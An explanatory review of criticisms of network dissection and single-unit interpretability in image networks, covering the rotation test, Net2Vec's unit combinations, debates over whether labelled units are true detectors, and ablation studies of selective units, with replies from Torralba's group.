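# Criticisms of network dissection and single-unit interpretability, and the replies of Torralba's group

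## How network dissection labels units, and the rotation test

Network dissection is a method for labeling the internal units of an image-recognition network. A researcher runs a trained network on images in which people have outlined lamps, wheels, grass and hundreds of other things, and checks where in each image each unit responds. A unit that responds mostly on lamps gets the label "lamp". Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced the method in *Network Dissection* (2017), in computer-vision researcher Antonio Torralba's group at MIT.

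These labels are useful only if it makes sense to name single units, and critics have disputed that on several grounds. Some hold that a network spreads each concept over many units, some that the units with the clearest preferences matter little to accuracy, and some that many units respond to unrelated things. Torralba's group answered part of this criticism with experiments between 2017 and 2020. In the first, the group replaced a layer's units with mixtures of those units and counted how many labels remained. Researchers were still running versions of that test in November 2026.

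Most of the networks studied are convolutional networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers. A unit in a convolutional layer is a filter, a small block of weights that slides across the output of the layer below and produces one number, its activation, at each position. (In a fully connected layer, a unit is a single neuron with one activation for the whole image.) At any one position, the activations of a layer's units are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit. These axes are called the unit basis. A direction in the space is a weighted combination of units, and a single unit is a direction with only one non-zero weight. If each concept has its own unit, the layer has a local code. In a distributed code, many units together represent each concept, and each unit helps represent many concepts.

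### From activation map to label

Network dissection starts with a unit's activation map, the grid of its activations at every position in one image. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that was the main network in the original test, the grid is 13 by 13, so each entry covers a sizeable patch of the image.

To get names for the units, Bau and colleagues merged five labelled image collections into one, called Broden (for "broadly and densely labeled"). It covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and 11 colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, though scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

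To score unit $k$, they collect its activations at every position in every Broden image and find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of them exceed. They then enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image and keep the region where the activation reaches $T_k$. That region is the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$ for image $x$. If $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels with the label $c$, the score is the intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the area that either covers:

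$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums run over the images that have at least one label in the same category as $c$.

In an invented example, a unit's mask covers 10,000 pixels across all the images, the "lamp" labels cover 6,000, and 1,000 pixels belong to both. The union is 10,000 + 6,000 − 1,000 = 15,000 pixels, so the IoU is 1,000 / 15,000, or about 0.067.

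Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient enough that the invented unit passes even though nine tenths of its mask lies off the lamps and it misses five sixths of the lamp pixels. But the fixed 0.5% prevents high scores for very common concepts. If a colour fills a fifth of all pixels, even a unit that tracks it faithfully cannot score much above 0.025. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not how networks rank.

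A unit that passes the threshold for several concepts keeps only its best-scoring label. A layer's score is the number of different concepts among its units' labels, called the number of unique detectors, so five units labeled "lamp" add one to the total.

The labels are fairly accurate except in the first layer. Bau and colleagues showed paid raters the image patches that most activate a unit and asked whether a phrase described them. For the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, against 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there because Broden has too few words for the simple patterns that those units respond to.

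### The claim under test

Four years earlier, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had given a reason to think that naming units is arbitrary. The paper is best known for adversarial examples, which are images changed imperceptibly so that a network misclassifies them, but its first result is about units.

The usual way to interpret a unit was to collect the images that activate it most and see what they had in common. Szegedy and colleagues did this for random directions as well. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of a layer's activations on image $x$, the top images for unit $i$ are those that maximise $\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$, where $e_i$ has a 1 in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere. For a random direction, they replaced $e_i$ with a vector $v$ of random weights. In both a small network that recognises handwritten digits and AlexNet, the top images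 for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit. For instance, the top images for one random direction in the digit network were digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning lies in "the space, rather than the individual units".

The evidence was thin, consisting of a few rows of pictures compared by eye, with no score. It also covered only the images with the most extreme responses along each direction, and Szegedy and colleagues noted that such an analysis does not explain what happens on the rest. Still, Bau and colleagues took the claim seriously. They called it the default assumption and designed the rotation test as a direct reply to it.

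They set out two hypotheses. The first is that most directions in the space correspond to some interpretable concept, so units look meaningful only because any direction would. The second is that interpretable directions are rare, and training settles on a special basis in which those directions line up with units. If the units are replaced with random mixtures of themselves, the first hypothesis predicts that the particular concepts will change but the number of unique detectors will stay about the same, while the second predicts that the number will fall.

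### Rotating conv5

The test used an AlexNet trained on Places205, a set of 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories such as kitchen and coast. Its fifth convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 units. Bau and colleagues drew a random orthogonal matrix $Q$ uniformly from all rotations of 256-dimensional space and computed $Qf(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the vector of the 256 activations at a position. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of all the old ones, but the rotation preserves all lengths and angles. They then ran network dissection on the new coordinates as though they were units.

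The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations $Q^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 (no rotation) and 1 (the full $Q$). Any rotation is a combination of turns within separate planes, and $Q^{\alpha}$ makes each turn by a fraction $\alpha$ of its full angle. The number of detectors fell as $\alpha$ rose.

The results therefore supported the second hypothesis, though random directions still produced about a fifth as many detectors as the units did. The group's longer account of the method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), partly explains what Szegedy and colleagues saw. It compares the best unit for a concept with the best rotated direction for it. In some cases, such as heads, the top images for the rotated direction looked highly consistent, but its IoU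 over the whole dataset was lower than the unit's, so the top images alone can make a random direction look like a better detector than it is. The paper also reports ten repeats of the full rotation on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes (Places365) and one on objects (ImageNet). The number of detectors fell in both networks, and it fell further in the scene network, which had more to begin with.

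None of this changes what the network can compute. Let $g$ stand for everything after conv5, so that the network's output is $g(f(x))$. Define a new upper part $g'(r) = g(Q^{\mathsf{T}} r)$, which first undoes the rotation. Since $Q^{\mathsf{T}}Q$ is the identity,

$$g'(Qf(x)) = g(Q^{\mathsf{T}}Qf(x)) = g(f(x)).$$

The two networks give the same answer on every image, and one has five times as many unique detectors as the other.

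To test whether training could find the rotated version, Zhou and colleagues froze the lower layers of an AlexNet, reset the three fully connected layers at the top and retrained them. Accuracy was 50.3% before the reset, 51.9% after retraining on the unrotated activations and 51.7% after retraining on randomly rotated ones. Adding batch normalization (a step that rescales each layer's activations during training) also changed accuracy little, from about 50.0% to 50.5%, but it considerably reduced the number of detectors. Zhou and colleagues guess that the rescaling makes it easy for the axes to rotate during training. Accuracy is therefore very weak evidence of whether individual units match concepts that people can name.

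### What a random rotation leaves open

The rotation test shows that units are more interpretable than random directions, but not that they are the most interpretable directions, because nobody searched for those.

Suppose a layer has two units, and lamps give the activations (1, 0) and beds give (0, 1), a perfect local code. Rotate the axes by 45 degrees, and lamps become (0.71, −0.71) and beds (0.71, 0.71). The first new coordinate responds equally to lamps and beds, so it is a poor detector of either. The rotation loses no information, since subtracting the second coordinate from the first makes lamps stand out again, but a method that scores one coordinate at a time can miss that information.

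Now suppose instead that the direction for lamps is 10 degrees from the first unit, and the direction for beds is 10 degrees from the second. After a 45-degree rotation, the nearest axis to the lamp direction is 35 degrees away. The units are still closer to the concepts than the rotated axes are, so they would do better in a rotation test. But a 10-degree rotation would have given better axes than either set.

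With 256 units, random axes are a weak baseline. A fixed direction typically has a weight of only 1/16 on each random axis, and the nearest axis is usually about 80 degrees away. Units could be quite badly aligned with the network's concepts and still match them much better than random axes do. The 80% drop is therefore good evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' claim that units are nothing special, but rather weak evidence that a concept belongs to a unit.

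The count also depends on Broden's 1,197 concepts. A direction that picks out anything else is not counted, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge, and this applies to both units and rotated directions. The test also measures only what units respond to, not whether the network needs them. The group studied that question in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) by switching units off.

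### Why the unit basis might be special

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, repeated the rotation test to check whether the ReLU could explain its result. The ReLU is an operation that follows most layers in a convolutional network. It acts on each unit separately, setting negative activations to zero and leaving positive ones unchanged.

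A ReLU is sensitive to the choice of axes. If two units have the values 1 and −1, the ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. Rotating them clockwise by 45 degrees first gives 0 and −1.41, which the ReLU turns into 0 and 0, so no later layer can recover the 1. Godfrey and colleagues found that a linear change before a ReLU can be undone by another linear change after it only if the first change reorders the units, rescales each by a positive factor, or does both. Such changes leave every axis an axis. Without a ReLU, any invertible change can be undone, so no set of axes has an advantage over another. With a ReLU, a unit can be active for lamps and exactly zero for everything else, whereas a mixture of units has no cut-off of its own. Training can therefore benefit from putting a concept on an axis.

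If this is right, the drop should disappear where there is no ReLU. Godfrey and colleagues tested three networks trained on ImageNet: a ResNet-50, whose layers come in blocks that add their result to their input and then apply a ReLU; the same network without the ReLU at the end of each block; and a ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks this ReLU. The number of interpretable units fell with rotation in the ordinary ResNet-50, as it had in AlexNet, but stayed level in the modified one and rose in the ConvNeXt. Both networks without the ReLU also had far fewer interpretable units before rotation. Three networks are a small sample, but the result fits the explanation well, and it means that the 2017 finding does not apply to every layer of every vision network.

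Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this kind of basis privileged, meaning that something in the network makes concepts more likely to line up with the axes. They add that concepts often still fail to line up, for instance when a layer stores more of them than it has units.

The ReLU also explains why two rotation experiments seem to conflict. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, rotated the layers of a small convolutional network one after another, before the ReLU, freezing each rotated layer and retraining the rest. The network had been 92% accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and retraining could not restore that accuracy. The error rose about as much as if those layers had kept random weights. Zhou and colleagues had found almost no loss, but they rotated the activations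 after the ReLU, just before a fully connected layer that could absorb the inverse rotation into its weights.

### Do different networks share axes?

One can also test the unit basis without a list of concepts. If the axes are arbitrary, two separately trained networks should not tend to agree on them. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, paired the units of two vision networks to maximize the correlation between partners, then gradually rotated one network with the same $Q^{\alpha}$ and measured the match again. The match declined with rotation in both early and late layers. This held for networks that differed only in their random starting weights, for different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) and for different training sets. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, also report consistent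 axes between vision networks and brains.

Brown and colleagues had reached a more negative answer to much the same question. They found the best one-to-one pairing between the units of two networks, and in all but the narrowest networks the paired units were less correlated when the networks were trained than when they were untrained. The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. Khosla and Williams show that units match better across networks than they would in a rotated basis, which is a low bar for the reasons above, and they say that the axes are not identical. Brown and colleagues show that the networks are far from sharing one set of units.

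In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (November 2026), de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues finally made the comparison with the best rotation, for language models. They gave 627 sentences to 12 models from six families. For each unit in one model, they found the most correlated unit in another, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. They did this with the models' own axes, with random rotations, and with a rotation optimised to make the match as good as possible.

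Between models, the average correlation was 0.27 on the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap is small, but the models' own axes did better in all 12 pairs. The optimised rotation did far better than either. De Varda and colleagues found the same order when they looked for single axes that track linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is. The best rotation reached average correlations between 0.59 and 0.78, depending on the property. Each property had its own rotation, whereas the same units were used for all of them, but a single rotation fitted to all 16 tasks together did almost exactly as well. So these models do have a better set of axes than their units, at least for these properties, much as in the example with the 10-degree turn.

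De Varda and colleagues found an advantage for single-unit axes in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. This complicates the ReLU explanation, because no operation like a ReLU acts on the residual stream unit by unit. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that hard tasks push networks towards the same single-unit axes, but their argument requires such an operation and so does not predict an advantage here. The advantage is mostly learned. In one family of models the gap averaged 0.003 before training, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues suggest that it may come from Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately and so, like a ReLU, treats the axes as special.

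It is less certain how far this applies to the vision networks in the original dispute. De Varda and colleagues measured correlations in language models, whereas Bau and colleagues measured overlap with outlined objects. De Varda and colleagues also note that units in convolutional networks seem to lie much closer to the best rotation, citing the full version of Khosla and colleagues' study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. They think language may require more sharing of units because the same list of numbers has to represent grammar, word meaning and discourse context at once.

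## Net2Vec and whether one unit can carry a concept

The rotation test compares single units with random directions. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, made a harder comparison by fitting a combination of units to each concept and measuring how far the best single unit fell short of that combination.

Net2Vec criticized labelling units one at a time for two reasons. First, a network that interprets complex scenes may need to represent far more things than it has units, in which case at least some of them must depend on combinations of units. AlexNet's conv5, for example, has 256 units, while Broden has 1,197 concepts. Second, researchers had mostly looked at the images that activate a unit most strongly, which tend to be the easy cases.

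The counting argument is correct, but it only rules out a separate unit for every concept. A particular concept, such as "lamp", could still have its own unit, and a classifier may not need many of Broden's concepts. So Fong and Vedaldi measured whether one unit is enough to represent a concept, and whether a unit represents only one concept. These questions can have different answers. If ten units each respond to a different breed of dog and nothing else, no single unit is enough to represent "dog", yet each one helps represent only that concept.

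### One weight per unit

Fong and Vedaldi mainly studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They took over network dissection's threshold $T_k$ for each unit $k$, and marked each position in an image 1 if the unit was above it and 0 if not. For each concept they then learned a weight $w_k$ for every unit in the layer, and predicted where the concept was with

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{I}(A_k(x) > T_k)\Big).$$

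Here $A_k(x)$ is the unit's activation map on image $x$, $\mathbb{I}$ is the 1 or 0 just described, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The predicted region is where $M$ exceeds ½, that is, where the weighted sum is positive.

Suppose the weights for "dog" are 2 for a unit that responds to muzzles, 1 for a unit that responds to fur and −4 for a unit that responds to wool. A position where only the muzzle and fur units are above their thresholds gets a sum of 3 and counts as dog. If the wool unit is also above its threshold, the sum is −1 and the position does not count as dog.

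For the 682 concepts with outlines, Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights and chose the best single unit on one part of Broden, then tested both on the rest. They computed IoU only on images that contain the concept, so detecting dogs in images without any did not lower a combination's score. In a second task, covering 1,189 concepts, they learned a weighted sum of the units' average activations to classify whether an image contained the concept, and tested it on equal numbers of images with and without the concept.

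### Is one unit enough?

For most concepts, the learned combination did at least as well as the best single unit. Fong and Vedaldi report these shares of concepts for each layer:

| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

The exceptions are weak evidence for single units. Most of them were concepts with fewer than 100 training images, where the weights overfitted, or objects that cover less than 1% of the image, where training was unstable. In the last convolutional layers of several networks, combinations scored on average two to four times as high as single units. They scored five to six times as high in networks trained on tasks without human labels, such as predicting the sound that goes with a video.

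Not all the units were necessary. When Fong and Vedaldi kept only the conv5 units with the largest weights and learned new weights for those, segmentation was best with 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Using more than 8 units made segmentation of parts and materials worse, which they attributed to unstable learning. So 8 units worked best with this training procedure and amount of data, but the network does not necessarily need 8 units to represent a wheel.

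The concept "dog" illustrates the complaint about easy cases. The best single unit for it had an IoU of zero on many dog images, often because its activation never reached the threshold. A score pooled over the dataset counts the missed pixels but does not show that the unit missed entire dogs. Fong and Vedaldi ranked the images with non-zero scores and looked at one from each tenth of the ranking. The combination of units outlined dogs recognisably in most of these images, even near the bottom, while the single unit did so only near the top.

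The fixed threshold probably explains part of this. It limits how much of a common concept one unit can cover, while a combination can join the small regions of many units into a larger one. That would help most with colours, which cover many pixels, and the combinations did use the most units for colours.

### Does a unit serve only one concept?

Unit 66 in conv5 responded to sheep, horses and cows, and Fong and Vedaldi interpret it as a unit for the torsos of farm animals. Network dissection would give this unit a single label, and a reader of the labels might well take it for a sheep unit. But this is not a clear case of a distributed code, because if the unit responds to the torsos of farm animals, it serves one concept that Broden has no label for. Zhou and colleagues had themselves noticed similar units, such as one in GoogLeNet (another image classifier) that responds to both horses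 and dogs.

Fong and Vedaldi also counted how many concepts each unit was the best match for. About 15% of conv1 units were the best match for at least 20 concepts in segmentation and at least 30 in classification, and so were several units in the other layers. But every concept has a best unit, however poor the match, and conv1 has so few units that the average one must be the best match for 10.7 of the 682 concepts in segmentation. The count therefore reflects how few units there are, and doesn't show that a unit is useful for all 20 concepts.

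### Reading a concept out and using it

The comparison somewhat favors combinations by design. A single unit is one possible setting of the weights, so a procedure that can choose all 256 weights should do at least as well unless it overfits or stops at a poor solution. The size of the gap is therefore more informative than its direction, but running the same test on an untrained network would help show how much of the gap comes from the extra adjustable weights alone.

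A readout that uses all the units also cannot settle whether concepts align with individual units, which is what the rotation test examined. In the classification task, rotating the layer and the readout's weights in the same way leaves every image's score unchanged, just as the upper part of a network can undo a rotation. The readout is therefore equally accurate on a perfect local code and on a thoroughly mixed version of it, and only the comparison with single units distinguishes the two.

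More importantly, a good readout does not show that the network uses the same combination. The researcher trains the readout's weights, while the next layer has its own weights. Suppose two units respond to dogs, but the next layer gives the second a weight of zero. A readout could rely equally on both units and find dogs well, even though switching off the second would not change the network's output. This applies to single units too, since a high IoU only shows that someone could use the unit to find dogs.

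A result in *Net2Vec* suggests that its vectors partly reflect the task the researchers chose. When Fong and Vedaldi trained the weights to outline dogs, the resulting vector was closest to those for "cat" and "horse", but when they trained them on the same network to tell whether an image contained a dog, the closest vectors were those for "muzzle" and "paw".

Fong and Vedaldi also found that units with a high IoU for a concept tended to get large positive weights in the combination of units representing it. This correlation was statistically significant for 82% of concepts in conv5, against 47% in conv1. With 256 units, a correlation of only about 0.16 is significant, but they describe the relationship as often strong. So the labels from network dissection do seem to identify major contributors to a concept, though a labelled unit should not be taken for the concept's whole representation.

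### Do labelled units detect objects?

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, object to the word "detector". They measured how many examples of an object a unit misses and how often it responds to other things.

Gale and colleagues' main example is a unit in AlexNet's first fully connected layer. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show monarch butterflies. But the test set has 1,241 monarchs, so a threshold that admits only those 60 images misses 95% of them. They therefore also used the threshold with the highest informedness, which is the share of monarchs above the threshold plus the share of other images below it, minus 1. The unit scored 0.82, so both shares must be at least 82%. Yet more than 99% of the images above this threshold were not monarchs, because only about 1 image in 580 shows a monarch and even a modest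 rate of false alarms produces far more false alarms than hits.

Gale and colleagues then tested all 49 units that network dissection had labelled "bus" in one layer from each of three networks. They used 100,000 ImageNet images, of which 300 showed buses, and counted how many of the 100 images that activated each unit most showed buses. The highest count was 58. The two units with the best IoU in VGG-16 (0.15 each) had counts of 45 and 53. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the best IoU for "bus" had a count of zero.

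A random 100 images would contain 0.3 buses on average, so most of these units clearly respond more strongly to buses than to other things. Some of the apparent errors may be buses in pictures that ImageNet labels as something else. Gale and colleagues accept that the meaning of "detector" is partly a question of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that some threshold should give more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. With 300 buses in 100,000 images, that requires a false-alarm rate below 0.3%, which is strict for one unit in a hidden layer. Still, this standard is closer to what most people mean by "bus detector" than an IoU of 0.04 is.

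The group's best-known example looks much more favourable. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained to classify scenes. The unit matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%, although the network had not been given airplane labels. The labels used to measure this match came from another network, whose own average IoU on objects was only 23.4%, so 9.0% is less poor than it sounds. A simple threshold on the unit also separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the share of airplanes above the threshold and the share of other images below it. Bau, Zhu and colleagues do not cite Gale and colleagues or present this result as a reply to them.

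The two results are compatible, because the units behave in much the same way but one group reported a flattering number and the other an unflattering one. An informedness of 0.82 is the same as a balanced accuracy of 91%, so by this measure the butterfly unit does better than the airplane unit. And if unit 150 correctly classifies 85.6% of airplanes and 85.6% of everything else, then about 99% of the ImageNet images above its threshold are not airplanes, because only two of the thousand classes are airplanes.

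Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give a reason to trust IoU more than balanced accuracy. They ran two checks on 18 ways of scoring a unit's label. In the first, they deleted half of a concept's labels at random. In the second, they added about as many false labels as there were true ones. A sound score should fall in both. In tests on real networks, IoU fell for 93.6% of units in the first check and 99.8% in the second. Balanced accuracy fell for 98.7% in the first but only 53.7% in the second, because the false labels for a rare concept are a tiny share of the images without the concept. A score based only on a unit's top images did even worse in the second check, where it never fell.

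This supports network dissection's choice of score but not its cutoff, because the checks show whether a score falls when the label gets worse, not how high it should be for the label to be accepted. On units whose concept was already known, such as those in a classifier's final layer, plain correlation was better than IoU at ranking correct labels above wrong ones (0.88 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect). IoU ignores how strongly a unit responds once it is past the activation threshold.

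### What the group accepted

Torralba's group does not seem to have answered *Net2Vec* directly. The rotation test predates *Net2Vec*, and none of the group's papers discussed in this section cites it. But the group had never claimed that one unit holds a whole concept. In 2017 Bau and colleagues wrote that they expected "partially nonlocal representations", and that earlier work had often found concepts aligned with several units. They said they were measuring how well single units align with concepts, not the discriminative power of the whole layer. Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation that the method cannot identify groups of units that jointly represent one concept.

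In 2018 the group went further and used combinations itself. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, trained a classifier over all the units of a network's last convolutional layer for each of 660 objects and parts. This gave them a vector $q_c$ for each concept $c$, much as in *Net2Vec*. They then took the weights $v$ that the network itself uses to score a class such as "living room", and rewrote them as a sum of concept vectors plus a remainder $r$:

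$$v = s_1q_{c_1} + s_2q_{c_2} + \dots + s_nq_{c_n} + r.$$

They added concepts one at a time, each time choosing the one that left the smallest remainder while keeping every $s_i$ positive. For one picture of a living room, "wall" contributed 24.8% of the score, "sofa" 9.3% and "table" 6.25%, while 40.2% remained unexplained.

Zhou and colleagues point out that explaining a decision with network dissection is a special case of this method, in which every concept vector is a single unit. When paid raters compared explanations of the same decision, they found the ones that used combinations of units more reasonable, on average, than the ones that used single labelled units. These ratings measure how convincing an explanation looks and don't test whether it is true of the network. Still, Zhou and colleagues accept that a concept can be a combination of units.

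It also reflects what the network uses more closely than *Net2Vec* does, because $v$ consists of the network's own weights. For a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, the remainder averaged 65.9%, so the 660 concepts left most of the network's behaviour unexplained. Zhou and colleagues warn that a larger vocabulary might not eliminate the remainder, since some decisions may depend on visual features that match no human concept.

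By 2020 the group was again writing mainly about single units, but with similar reservations. Bau and colleagues studied a network that generates kitchen pictures and found a unit that predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. The network often generated windows without activating that unit, and they took this as a sign that other units could produce them too. Their picture-editing tool therefore uses 20 units for each object.

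Later work has mostly studied combinations of units rather than single units. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) describes a search for better axes, which the rotation test did not include. The new axes were more interpretable than the units in both a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, still treat *Net2Vec* as the state of the art for outlining concepts, but argue that one combination per concept is too simple. They fitted a separate vector to each image in six newer networks, including transformers, which do not rely on convolution. The vectors for "car" fell into groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars, and some overlapped with those for "bus" and "truck".

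## Whether selective units matter: the ablation dispute

Ablation directly tests whether a network relies on a unit, which a good label or an accurate readout does not show. The experimenter fixes the unit's activation, usually at zero, and sees what the network then gets wrong. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind did this and concluded that units with strong preferences were no more important than the rest. Torralba's group replied a few months later.

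### Selectivity and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, mainly asked why some networks do well on new images while others only memorise their training images. Networks trained on partly shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster as more units were switched off. Among 200 networks trained on correct labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Good networks therefore seemed to depend little on any single unit, which made the researchers wonder whether the highly selective units that others had studied mattered.

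They measured a unit's preference with an index borrowed from neuroscience. If $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average on all the other classes, then

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}.$$

A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

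Morcos and colleagues then ablated units one at a time in three networks: a fully connected network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. If selective units matter most, removing them should raise the error most. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for almost all of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than others.

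Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that methods based on analysing them "may be misleading". They had measured selectivity for classes, not features, and said they did not know whether the result would carry over to features. This matters for network dissection because most of its labels are not classes. A unit that responded equally to grass in half of all scene classes, and not at all in the rest, would have a class selectivity of only about 0.33, even if it outlined the grass perfectly.

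### Damage to single classes

In their reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun, Bau and Torralba accept that class selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's effect on overall accuracy, but they object to using overall accuracy as the measure. A unit that affects accuracy on only a few classes cannot much change an average over hundreds of them.

Their main example is a unit that responds to beds, in conv5 of an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Switching it off lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Every class has the same number of test images, so overall accuracy is the plain average of the 365 class accuracies, and these two drops lower it by

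$$\frac{23 + 15}{365} \approx 0.10 \text{ points}.$$

That is about half of the overall drop, and the other 363 classes account for the remainder.

The bed unit was not unusual. Removing any single conv5 unit changed overall accuracy by less than 1 point, but for more than half of the units, it lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units tended to do more damage to the worst-hit class but less to overall accuracy. When they removed units one after another, always choosing the one that did most damage to a given class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after 5 units and by more than 40 after 10. Removing random units made almost no difference.

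*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports similar evidence from a general-purpose audio model, where removing class-specific units affected their classes more clearly than removing random units did.

### Could the largest drop be noise?

The reply summarises each unit by the largest drop in accuracy that switching it off causes in any class. With 365 classes, that drop can be sizeable by chance. The scene network had 200 test images per class. Suppose that switching off a unit changes a few answers at random, so that 3% of images go from right to wrong and another 3% from wrong to right. Average accuracy stays the same, but the changes vary between classes with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and the worst of the 365 classes drops by about 5 points. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and only 50 test images for each, the worst class would drop by about 11 points. Under these assumptions,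 a 10-point drop is unlikely to be pure noise in the scene network but could easily be noise in an ImageNet network.

Zhou and colleagues ran a control that partly addresses this. They rotated the layer at random, as in the rotation test, set one of the new coordinates to zero and measured the largest class drop again. Chance inflates this figure too, since it is also the largest of many. Removing a random direction still did less class-specific damage than removing a unit, both in AlexNet and in a ResNet18. But it also did slightly less damage overall. If removing a random direction changes fewer answers, it also produces less noise, so the comparison is not quite even.

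The pattern of affected classes is better evidence. If the losses were noise, the affected classes would not depend on what the unit responds to, but removing the bed unit lowered accuracy on rooms where people sleep, and removing the waterfall unit did so on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs. Zhou and colleagues also tested this link systematically. They trained a simple classifier on units from three networks to predict, from a unit's IoU with every concept, which class its removal would hurt most. They then tried the classifier on two networks that had started from different random weights, and it picked the right class out of 365 for 38.67% of units. We can therefore infer a fair amount about what a network uses a unit for from what the unit responds to.

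Like the original rotation test, the control is limited because random directions are a weak baseline. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a harder test, which would compare units with the mixtures of units that best represent the same feature. If removing a "curve" direction spread over many units hurt recognition of round objects more than removing single curve units did, the network would be relying more on the mixture.

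### Twenty units for a ski resort

Choosing the units whose removal does the most damage, then measuring that damage on the same images, makes it look larger than it is. In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues avoided this by ranking units on training images and using held-out images to measure the effect of removing them. They cite Morcos and colleagues but do not present the experiment as a reply to them.

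They used the layer of the VGG-16 scene classifier that contains the airplane unit, which has 512 units in all. For each class, they measured the network's balanced accuracy at telling it from all other classes, where chance is 50%. These are the results for "ski resort":

| Units in the layer | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
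| Without the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a score of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and a score of 53.5% means it recognises only about 7%. Results were similar for other classes. Removing each class's 20 most important units left an average score of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered the score by an average of 3.6 points.

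This is strong evidence that the network relies mostly on a small part of the layer to recognize any one class, but not that each class or concept has its own unit. Each of the 365 classes has 20 important units, drawn from only 512, so the average unit is among the top 20 for about 14 classes. Bau and colleagues also found that the units that best matched a concept were important to many classes, while those important to one class or none matched less well. One would expect this of a unit for snow or trees, which appear in many scene classes, so a result about class selectivity is little guide to such units. These findings fit a code in which a few units together represent each class or concept, as the small combinations in *Net2Vec* had suggested.

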